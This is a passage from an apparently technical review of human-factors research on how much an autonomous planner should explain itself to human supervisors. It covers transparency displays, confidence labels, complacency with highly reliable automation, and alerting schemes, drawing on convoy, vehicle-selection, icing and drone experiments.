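The convoy experiments bear more directly on how much an operator should see. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to each participant, six of which were wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants the information they needed to spot the wrong ones, so Wright and colleagues counted accepting a wrong suggestion as complacency.

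They ran two experiments with 60 people each, divided into three groups by how much RoboLeader explained. In the low-information experiment, the map marked hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the high-information experiment, it also marked hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader gave longer explanations that listed every hazard and how heavily each one had counted.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 (low information) | Wrong advice accepted, of 6 (high information) | Right advice rejected, of 12 (low information) | Right advice rejected, of 12 (high information) |
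|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 3.75 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 3.80 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.10 |

In the low-information experiment, showing a short reason cut complacent acceptance by almost two thirds, but adding the age of the information reversed most of that reduction. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. The result seems to support showing some reasoning but not too much, although the added item was only a few characters long and Wright and colleagues mainly blame its ambiguity. A designer who concluded from it that displays should show less might mistakenly remove the reason, which reduced complacent acceptance, and keep the timestamp.

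In the high-information experiment, the explanations made no reliable difference to how much wrong advice people accepted. The map seems to have mattered more. Among people who saw no reasons, wrong acceptances averaged 3.25 when the map showed hazards on one route and 1.00 when it showed them on both. This comparison is between different people in separate experiments, so it is less secure than the comparisons within each experiment. But it suggests that operators may catch errors better when they can see the situation, with or without an explanation from the agent.

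The fuller map also made people more sceptical of good advice. Without explanations, they accepted 2.25 fewer wrong suggestions but rejected 2.9 more right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a bad route is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which is likely for a diversion. The short reason in the low-information experiment had a much better trade-off. It prevented 2.11 wrong acceptances and added 0.25 wrong rejections, an increase that could have been due to chance.

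The experiments showed little sign that the explanations overloaded anyone. Average workload ratings with the longer explanations were 67 for people who saw no reasons, 63 for those who saw reasons and 61 for those who also saw the age of the information, though these differences were not reliable. Participants' pupils were reliably smaller in the groups that saw reasons, which also suggests less effort.

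The best evidence that fuller explanations can hurt performance comes from a side task in which participants watched camera feeds for threats. In the high-information experiment, people with the fullest explanations found an average of 40 threats, compared with 48 for those who saw reasons without the age of the information, a borderline difference (p = 0.052). Reading time alone doesn't explain the difference well, because the simulation paused from when a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they decided. The pause also made the experiment a less demanding test of overload than real operations, where a supervisor's other aircraft keep flying while the supervisor reads.

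### Letting operators choose what to see

A display can hide its reasoning until the operator chooses to open it. In their 2025 vehicle experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues compared this arrangement, which they call adaptable transparency, with a display that was always plain and one that was always full. They expected people who chose to open an explanation to read it more carefully, because they would have judged it worth the effort.

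In the experiment with 73 students, participants studied each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display. They chose the full one on 39% of missions. In another experiment, 88 students started each mission with the plain display and could click to open the full one at any time. They opened it on 43% of missions. The average across both experiments was 41%, but 33 of the 161 students never chose the full display and 16 chose it every time.

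Students chose the full display more often for missions that looked hard. The missions for which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Higher stakes made no reliable difference. Students chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display. In the experiment with 73 students, the hit rate with the choice was 91%, between those for the two fixed displays, and correct rejection rates did not differ reliably. Students also reported a higher workload when they had to choose, perhaps because choosing was another task. The higher workload did not reappear in the experiment with 88 students, who trusted the automation slightly more with the choice than with only the plain display.

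These experiments had a limited chance of finding a benefit, because even the always-full display did not reliably improve sensitivity in either. In the pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues, which adds four earlier experiments, the always-full display improved sensitivity but not correct rejections. It also led to faster correct decisions, lower workload ratings and higher trust and usability ratings than the always-plain display.

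Students found the same job less demanding with more on the screen, which weakens the argument that every panel uses up attention. The pooled analysis did not include the adaptable display, so it cannot show that a permanently full display is better than an optional one, but it does show what operators may lose when they leave the explanation closed.

They may also get less practice using the explanations. Among the 88 students, the full display had an advantage over the plain one in comparisons between students in their last block of missions, but not in their first. If people need time to learn how to use an explanation, someone who opens it on four missions in ten will learn more slowly.

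The students had only one job, and Tatasciore and colleagues made the full display quick to appear and free of serious clutter so as not to discourage its use. The experiments therefore left out most of the problems that an optional display is meant to avoid. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which participants who could request information did so on 68% of trials. Those participants decided faster and reported more trust than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Being able to request information seems better than having to read all of it, but operators don't have to read everything on a permanent panel.

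Vogl and colleagues recommend transparency on demand but did not test it. Their pilots either had the panel for a whole session or did not have it at all.

### When an optional explanation catches errors

Whether an optional display catches errors depends on when operators open it. Let s be the share of wrong recommendations for which the operator opens the explanation. Let q₁ be the correct rejection rate with the explanation open and q₀ the rate with it closed. The overall correct rejection rate is then

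Q = s·q₁ + (1 − s)·q₀

Suppose that q₀ is 55% and q₁ is 67%, as in Mercado's experiment without and with the agent's reasoning, and that the operator opens the explanation for 41% of wrong recommendations. The operator would then catch about 60% of errors overall. To match the 67% of a permanent display, the operator would have to catch about 84% of errors when the explanation was open, which is a lot to expect from more careful reading. If the operator opened it for 80% of wrong recommendations, catching 70% of those errors would be enough.

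Operators would therefore need to ask for more information mainly when the advice is wrong, which is hard to know beforehand. The 73 students had to choose their display before they saw the recommendation, so they could judge only by how hard the mission looked. A working supervisor could see the plan first and would probably ask about a strange one, such as a diversion that bypasses a closer airport, but would have no reason to ask about a bad plan that looks ordinary.

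## Whether stating the system's confidence helps operators catch its errors

Operators who open explanations only some of the time need a way to tell which recommendations to check. The autonomy could help by displaying a confidence level for each one. If a planner marked its least certain diversions and the marks were accurate, a supervisor with limited time could check those and accept the rest.

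### Reliability, confidence and uncertainty about the world

Suppose again that the planner recommends diverting the cargo aircraft to airport B. A display could express doubt in any of these ways:

- Overall reliability: 97% of the planner's past diversions were sound.
- Confidence in this case: the planner gives a 60% chance that B is the right choice.
- Uncertainty about the environment: there has been no wind report from B for two hours.

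A system's track record, including its overall reliability, applies equally to good and bad diversions, so it does not help operators tell them apart, but knowing it can still change their trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on automated target recognition, people who knew which kind of error the system tended to make trusted it more than people who did not.

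Confidence varies from case to case, so operators can use it to decide when to check, but not what to check. The missing wind report gives them something specific to check, but they still have to judge how likely it is to make the plan wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* draws this distinction, although both kinds of information overlap with Level 3 of the SAT model. Mercado's participants caught more errors when the display showed, for example, that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. A percentage alone might not have helped them in the same way.

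### Pilots and icing advice

Much of the hope for confidence displays comes from an experiment with pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

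The pilots who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Because there were two possible answers, a pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice without checking it would be right 75% of the time in those cases. Pilots commonly reported doing this, which also made them reject the low-confidence advice that was right.

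Low-confidence advice this poor is unusual. A designer who knew how often it was wrong could have improved the aid by reversing its low-confidence answers. The harder case for an operator is advice that is doubtful but still more likely right than wrong.

### Confidence labels on 200 missions

Tatasciore and colleagues tested that case in the vehicle experiment with 131 students. Sixty-seven saw a label with each recommendation stating that the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters taught them that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The other 64 saw no labels.

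Every student completed 100 missions with the plainer display and 100 with the fuller one, in an order that varied between students. After each mission, they learned whether the Recommender and their own choice had been right, and rated their workload. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the experimenters assigned them like this:

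| Label | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The next table compares the two displays across all students, and then the students without labels to those with them.

| Measure | Plainer display | Fuller display | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
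| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | 57.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 59.5 |

The fuller display reliably changed every measure except how often operators rejected wrong advice. (One table in the paper swaps the two hit rates, but the detailed breakdown and the statistical tests support the order given here.) The labels made no reliable difference to any measure.

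The students did not ignore the labels, however. Among those who saw them, behaviour changed from mission to mission:

| Measure | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

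All the differences were reliable except the one in sensitivity. Students were more cautious when the Recommender's stated confidence was lower and more willing to agree with it when its stated confidence was higher. Each confidence level appeared on half the missions, and Tatasciore and colleagues think the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Students without confidence labels rejected 73% of the Recommender's wrong advice. Students with labels rejected 74% when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but 64% when it was highly confident. These averages suggest that the labels mostly made students less wary on the highly confident missions. The comparison is between different students, so the evidence is tentative, but it gives little sign that a low-confidence label helped students find errors.

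The results did not support Tatasciore and colleagues' hope that the labels and the fuller display would work together. The researchers had expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to study the Recommender's reasoning, and the fuller display to give them something to study. On missions where the Recommender was somewhat confident, students rejected 74% of wrong advice with the plainer display and 75% with the fuller one. They took longer on these missions than on those where it was highly confident, but the extra time did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

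### How much the labels could have helped

Even perfect use of the labels would have helped little in this experiment. Someone who accepted all highly confident advice and rejected the rest would accept 60% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.09 under the signal detection formulas in the first section. The students without labels already had a d′ of 1.99, so their own judgement separated right advice from wrong much better than the labels alone did.

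Combining the two sources would still help a little. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal threshold for an operator with a d′ of 1.99 is about −0.55 without labels. With labels, it is about −1.10 for highly confident advice and −0.20 for somewhat confident advice. The model predicts that ideal thresholds would produce about 87.2 good decisions per 100 missions without labels and 88.7 with them. An experiment with about 65 students in each group could easily fail to detect a gain of 1.5 decisions. The result is good evidence that these labels did not help much, but weaker evidence that confidence displays cannot help.

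The value of a label also depends on the cost of each mistake. An operator who has no time to check should accept a recommendation when its chance of being right is greater than

R / (R + 1)

where R is the cost of accepting a bad plan relative to rejecting a good one. When the costs are equal, that threshold is 50%. Both labels are above it, so neither gives the operator a reason to reject anything unchecked. At a cost ratio of three to one, the threshold is 75%, which falls between the two labels.

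The table shows the total harm over 100 missions from three simple rules, with one unit for each good plan rejected.

| Cost of accepting one bad plan | Accept everything | Accept only highly confident advice | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 45 | 75 |
| 10 | 250 | 80 | 75 |

Following the label is the best of these rules when accepting a bad plan is between 1.5 and nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If it is more than nine times as harmful, even 90% confidence is too low to justify accepting a plan unchecked. A supervisor of passenger aircraft would need confidence much higher than 90%, or time to check every diversion.

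The students had time to check because choosing vehicles was their only task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may matter more to someone who is also doing another task. They cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people with a second task did better with alarms that showed several degrees of likelihood than with on-off alarms. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, however, people judging whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots did not benefit when an aid showed degrees of certainty, whether as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

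### Similar results outside aviation

Studies of other decisions have also found that stated confidence changes how often people agree with an AI without making them more accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing people an AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and did not reliably change their accuracy. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when a breast cancer aid displayed low confidence, users trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis.

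*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests one reason why stating confidence may not help. People accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions did not improve. They also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so a warning about those cases was of limited use.

Some results are positive. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more when the AI showed its confidence. An operator is most likely to benefit when they know something the software does not. For example, if a pilot has just radioed a wind report from airport B, a low-confidence label could prompt the supervisor to use that report.

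Letting operators take over may also help. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated ground robot across a grid with hidden craters that would end the mission. They could drive the robot themselves or let it drive. On some missions, the software first simulated its plan 100 times and converted the results into one of five statements of its confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good".

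Teams failed less often with these statements than without any. They also abandoned more missions, so some of the avoided failures may have been cancelled missions rather than successes. As with the pilots, the useful change was in participants' behavior, and their trust ratings did not reliably rise.

### What accurate confidence means

To help an operator catch errors, stated confidence has to be calibrated, so that advice given with 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. It also has to be higher, on average, for right advice than for wrong advice. A planner that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every plan is perfectly calibrated, but an operator learns no more from its stated confidence than from its overall reliability.

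Software can also separate good advice from bad while its stated confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose a planner states 99% confidence for plans that are right 90% of the time, and 95% for plans that are right 60% of the time. An operator who had learned how often each kind of plan is right could use these numbers, but one who took them literally would see almost no difference between the two and would accept far too many of the weaker plans.

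Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that their confident predictions are often wrong, while low-confidence predictions can be right. Drone software can have the same problem. Some of the intrusion alerts that Nguyen and colleagues selected were wrong despite high confidence.

The confidence labels in the vehicle experiment were more reliable than a real planner's might be. The experimenters assigned them to right and wrong recommendations in fixed proportions, so four in five wrong recommendations came with lower confidence, even when the Recommender had left out a factor such as rain. A real planner with no data about the rain would not lower its confidence because of it. Conlon's robot had a similar advantage because its simulations used each mission's actual layout. A planner with no record of a storm could simulate a diversion 100 times, complete it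 safely every time and report very high confidence.

### When the autonomy is confidently wrong

Three hypothetical planners each make 200 recommendations, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. Each planner labels half its recommendations high confidence and half low confidence, but some planners' labels are more accurate than others'. The operator accepts every high-confidence recommendation unchecked and checks every low-confidence one, catching 80% of the errors in the low-confidence group.

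| Planner's labels | Wrong advice labelled high confidence | Wrong advice labelled low confidence | Errors accepted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 40 | 18 |
| Uninformative | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Confidently wrong | 40 | 10 | 42 |

The operator does the same amount of checking in every row. With accurate labels, most of that checking goes where the errors are. With uninformative labels, the operator does no better than choosing which plans to check at random. When the planner is confidently wrong, the operator leaves most of its errors unchecked and accepts 12 more of them than with uninformative labels. Checking every recommendation would leave only 10 errors with any of the planners.

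Real people do not follow labels so strictly. The students rejected 64% of the wrong advice that was labelled highly confident. If they kept the same habits with each planner, they would accept about 14 of the 50 errors from the one with accurate labels and 17 from the confidently wrong one. This loss is much smaller than the strict rule-follower's, but it depends on students checking advice even when it is labelled highly confident. A busier supervisor might behave more like the strict rule-follower.

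Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people are affected when an AI states its confidence inaccurately. They asked 126 online participants to decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

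| AI's average confidence | Participants who judged its calibration correctly | Misuse rate | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | Not compared | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 41% | 7.2 |

Overstating the AI's confidence by ten points raised misuse by 13 points and cut the benefit of having the AI by more than a third. Understating it reduced the benefit by about as much, because participants rejected more good advice. Most participants shown overstated or understated confidence thought it was about right, and they trusted the AI about as much as those shown accurate confidence.

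Li and colleagues then ran the experiment with 126 other people, but told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. Among people with the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80% and the gain in accuracy did not change reliably. These participants came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as good as before.

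*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. This can happen when people reject too much good advice and the exaggeration makes them agree more often. In an aircraft control room, this would be a dangerous way to improve average accuracy, because operators would also have less warning of the plans most likely to cause an accident.

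### Warnings during drone supervision

A warning about one system can also draw operators' attention away from another. In *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability* (2022), Devlin, Brown and colleagues had 271 naval aviation trainees supervise several simulated drones for 42 minutes. Three automated systems helped them, but nobody told the trainees that each had a different reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might falter.

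After the alert, the trainees did better with the system it named but worse with one of the others, and their overall performance did not improve. They may have watched the named system more closely and the other less closely. Since the alert came at the same point for all the trainees, practice or fatigue could also explain some of the change. Similarly, a low-confidence warning about one aircraft could make someone supervising three more likely to miss an error on another.

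*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another vehicle experiment from the University of Western Australia, tested warning operators about their own trust. Some participants received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. A fuller display made participants' use of the advice more accurate, but the feedback did not, whether given alone or added to the fuller display.

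*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which people inspected a road for potholes using a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone judge the image or examine it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while people who examined the images themselves were still right more than 80% of the time.

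An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout, but it had little effect on the group that saw nothing else. This group inspected 15% of images themselves in good weather and 22% in bad weather, a difference that could be due to chance. Okamura and Yamada suggest that these participants saw the indicator fall but had too little time to learn what it meant for the drone's performance.

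The other four groups also received a cue when they appeared to trust the drone too much. The software counted a choice as overtrust if the participant used automatic inspection when manual inspection was more likely to be right. It gave a cue when the current choice and at least one of the previous two counted as overtrust. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

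All four groups given a cue inspected more images themselves in bad weather than in good weather. The written message had the largest effect, raising the share of images people inspected from 17% in good weather to 63% in bad. It was also the only cue that reliably improved sensitivity (d′) in bad weather, to 0.92 compared with 0.38 without a cue. Here, d′ measures how well the person and the drone together told potholes from sound road, so it does not directly show how well people recognised bad advice. Overall accuracy in bad weather was 72% with the message and 60% without a cue, but the five groups did not differ reliably.

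The experiment began with 194 people, but 78 steered the drone too far off course to finish in time. The results come only from those who handled the simulator well enough to complete the task, between 18 and 29 people in each group.

The cues may have worked better than the trust feedback in the vehicle experiment because they pointed to a better option, while feedback to check more carefully leaves people to find the error themselves. During the storm, inspecting the image manually was nearly always the better choice, so participants could benefit from following the cue without working out when the drone was wrong. The pilots with the icing aid also had a simple rule for low-confidence advice.

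Okamura and Yamada also gave their software the drone's true reliability. They suggest that a working system could estimate it from models of its sensors and algorithms. But if the estimate shows that the operator would do better, the software could hand over the inspection without waiting for signs of overtrust. If the estimate is too high, the indicator will show a reassuring number and the software will give no cue.

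## Whether displays prevent overtrust when the autonomy rarely fails

In most transparency experiments, the autonomy is wrong at least one time in ten. A diversion planner with that error rate would be too unreliable for a passenger aircraft. Such frequent errors also give participants a good reason to look for mistakes, and a display that helps them may do nothing for an operator who has stopped looking.

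### The automation conundrum

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) restates the automation conundrum, which Endsley had named in an earlier paper. The more automation there is, or the more reliable it is, the less likely supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. "More automation" can mean that it covers more functions, runs for longer, handles longer sequences of tasks or has more authority.

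Endsley attributes the resulting accidents to poor information displays, lapses in vigilance, and the loss of engagement that comes from watching a task instead of doing it. A transparency display directly addresses only the first cause.

Supervisors who lose track of a flight may not realise it. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. This matters because people who realise they don't understand a situation usually act cautiously and gather more information. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45% reported becoming more complacent.

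Part of the evidence for the conundrum concerns how much of a task is automated. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is separate from its reliability, since a planner that only recommends diversions can be right more often than one that flies the whole route, or less often.

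In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, with one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed the failures. Those who didn't notice them most needed to become more doubtful, but the automation had appeared perfect to them and their trust rose.

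The experiment had no comparison group using less reliable automation, so it can't show that reliability caused the misses. The failures may instead have been hard to see.

### Where people look

A common account of attention explains the conundrum without assuming that supervisors are lazy. In Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), a computational model predicts when pilots will fail to notice unexpected events from four factors:

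- salience, or how strongly something catches the eye
- expectancy, or how likely the person thinks it is that a place holds new information
- effort, or how hard it is to look there
- value, or how much the information matters

The same four factors predict ordinary scanning quite well. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual attention in a study of pilots in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit.

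A new operator, for example, reads every line of the panel that explains the cargo aircraft's diversions, because any line might reveal a mistake. After 500 sound diversions, the lines are just as easy to read and a mistake would matter just as much, but the operator no longer expects to find one. Adding more reasons to the panel would not restore that expectation and would make the panel harder to read.

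Researchers disagree about whether operators are wrong to check automation less when it has a good record. Some theorists, whom Gegoff and colleagues cite, consider this adaptive. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a different conclusion for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In its model, the best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, and people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they nearly always do for someone supervising three aircraft.

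Eye-tracking offers some evidence that trust in automation is linked to how often people look at it. In the NASA-supported analysis *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in which automation helped with a monitoring task. They measured trust on Lee and See's three foundations: performance, process and purpose. People who trusted the automation more because of its performance looked at it less often, but trust based on its process or purpose showed no such correlation.

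This is mildly encouraging for advocates of transparency, because explanations are supposed to build trust in the process. But three experiments could easily miss a weak correlation, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Someone who rarely looks will see fewer errors and may therefore trust the automation more, as in the experiment by Sibley and colleagues.

*Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 75 people tracked a target and monitored a system over three sessions, with help from a signalling aid. Their performance-based trust rose over time, and they looked at the monitoring task less. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can help operators calibrate their trust. However, the aid was right only 70% of the time, so these changes could equally be a step towards overtrust.

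How people move their eyes is harder to interpret than how often they look. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, found that people with more performance-based trust moved their eyes between displays in a more random order. This may not mean they scanned carelessly, because Sibley's participants who caught the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern around the time of the failure than those who missed it.

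### Reliable and unreliable advice with the same display

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether a fuller display could counter the effects of both low and high reliability. They randomly assigned 193 people to four groups, each of which chose vehicles for 120 missions. The Recommender gave accurate information and the right plan on 65% of missions for two groups and on 90% for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group saw the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, while the other also saw which hazards had gone into the scores and how much each had changed them.

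Participants did not know the exact percentages, but their training described the Recommender as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable". They had up to 60 seconds for each mission and learned afterwards whether the plan and the information had been right.

The fuller display protected against disuse. With the plainer display, people had a lower hit rate when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the fuller display, the Recommender's reliability made no detectable difference. To score a hit, though, a participant had to accept the right plan and also judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Some of the missing hits may therefore have come from people who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information.

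The fuller display did not protect against overtrust. When the Recommender was right 90% of the time, people rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67% with the plainer one. With the less reliable Recommender, people using the fuller display rejected 76%, apparently because they expected more errors and were more willing to look for them.

That 11-point gap is tentative. It was statistically significant in a planned comparison (p = 0.02), but Gegoff and colleagues found no significant overall effect of transparency on rejecting wrong advice, and no significant evidence that its effect depended on the Recommender's reliability (p = 0.12). These results therefore don't establish that the fuller display helped people catch the weaker Recommender's errors. The rates for the 90% groups also rest on few cases, because at most 12 of their missions involved faulty information,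 and the recommended plan was still right on some of those.

Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable Recommender and 2.30 for the less reliable one. Chen and colleagues had predicted that trust would follow reliability when people used a transparent display. It did so with both the transparent display and the plainer one, and the transparent display did not reliably widen the gap. People could have learned which Recommender was more reliable from their training and from the feedback after each mission.

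Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the fuller display less closely when the Recommender was more reliable, but they can't rule out that people looked at the faulty figures without understanding them. Either way, people accepted about a third of the wrong plans from a system that erred far more often than a real diversion planner should.

### Ten seconds a check

Suppose that an operator can check a recommendation in 10 seconds and that the check always works. The time spent checking for each error found is

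T = t / e

where t is the length of a check and e is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

| How often the autonomy is wrong | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 40 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |

If each check takes 10 seconds and the autonomy is wrong one time in four, the operator finds an error every 40 seconds on average. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the operator spends 2.8 hours checking for each error, or about 4.3 hours if the checks catch only 65% of errors. Diversions are also spread out over time. At the same 1-in-1,000 error rate, a supervisor who handled one diversion every working day would meet a wrong one about once in four years.

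The checks can be worthwhile even when errors are rare. In the earlier cargo example, a bad diversion cost $100,000 on average. If one diversion in 1,000 is bad, a perfect check saves an average of $100. At $60 an hour, ten seconds of the operator's time costs about 17 cents. On those figures alone, checking would save money unless fewer than one diversion in 600,000 were bad. A check also does harm if it takes attention from another aircraft that needs it, but at one error in 1,000, that harm would have to average about $100 per check to justify skipping it.

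Each check saves $100 on average, but 999 in 1,000 change nothing, and the operator will probably make hundreds of these before one that prevents a disaster. If attention depends heavily on expectancy, the operator will attend less and less to a check that is well worth making.

### Why laboratories use unreliable autonomy

By the same arithmetic, rare failures take a long time to study. To estimate how well one person catches errors, an experimenter might want that person to see 20 of them. At one error in 1,000 missions, this takes 20,000 missions, or about 139 hours at 25 seconds each. Gegoff's participants averaged 13.5 seconds for correct decisions with the fuller display, but even at that pace the experiment would take 75 hours. In a session of 120 missions, about 89% of participants would never see an error.

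Researchers have therefore used autonomy that fails often. In a talk on NASA-funded work, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) described the roughly 30% error rates in the team's earlier experiments as "unrealistically high". In one of those experiments, trust grew over the session only when the automation made no errors. Yamani next asked whether researchers could measure changes in workload and readiness to intervene when people monitor highly reliable air mobility systems.

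An experimenter can avoid the 139 hours by planting a single failure for each person, much as Sibley and colleagues did. Each participant then contributes only one success or one miss, so the experiment needs many more people. It would need about 145 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 34% to 50% in the share who catch the failure. That is three times the size of Gegoff's groups, but feasible. The experiment would show how many people catch a failure, but not whether those who do are good at telling right advice from wrong or just reject a lot of advice. Even one failure in a 40-minute session is also very frequent by aviation standards.

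### Alerts when an assumption breaks

If operators no longer expect errors, a display could draw their attention to problems instead of relying on them to look. It would keep the planner's reasons in the background until one of the planner's assumptions failed. For the cargo aircraft, an alert might appear when the fuel burned differs from the forecast or the wind report for airport B is too old to use.

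A monitor could save the operator a lot of checking time. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong plans and 1% of right ones. In 1,000 plans with one error, it would raise about 11 flags. The operator would spend about two minutes checking for each error found, instead of the 2.8 hours needed when checking every plan.

Most of those flags would still be false, with only about one in 12 marking a real error, and false alarms are a common reason people neglect a warning system. The monitor would also miss one error in ten, so about one unflagged plan in 9,900 would be wrong. Because the monitor is itself reliable automation, the conundrum would now apply to it, and an operator would have even less reason to check the unflagged plans than the original ones. A monitor can also test only the assumptions its designers thought to include, and a fuel sensor that reads too high may violate none of them.

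Researchers have tested alerts of roughly this kind, but not with rare failures. Okamura and Yamada's written cue made people inspect more images themselves, but this was during a storm in which the drone was wrong half the time. Devlin and colleagues gave naval aviation trainees an alert that drew attention to the system it named, and performance with another system suffered. Confidence labels can also direct attention, but they may make operators less wary of errors labeled high-confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting operators open an explanation when they wanted one did not improve accuracy over a fixed display, so this option is no substitute for an alert.

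### Practice failures

Another possible remedy is to make failures less rare by planting harmless ones. If a training system inserted enough false plans to raise the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50, an operator would find an error after about eight minutes of checking. The operator would have a reason to keep looking, and the employer would learn how many errors each operator catches.

None of the transparency experiments tested practice failures as a remedy, but some results suggest how they might go wrong. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, people who missed a failure came to trust the automation more. A practice failure that the operator doesn't notice could also increase trust unless someone points it out afterwards. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. Gegoff's participants with the more reliable Recommender encountered faulty information on about one mission in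 ten. They received feedback every time but still accepted about a third of its wrong plans.

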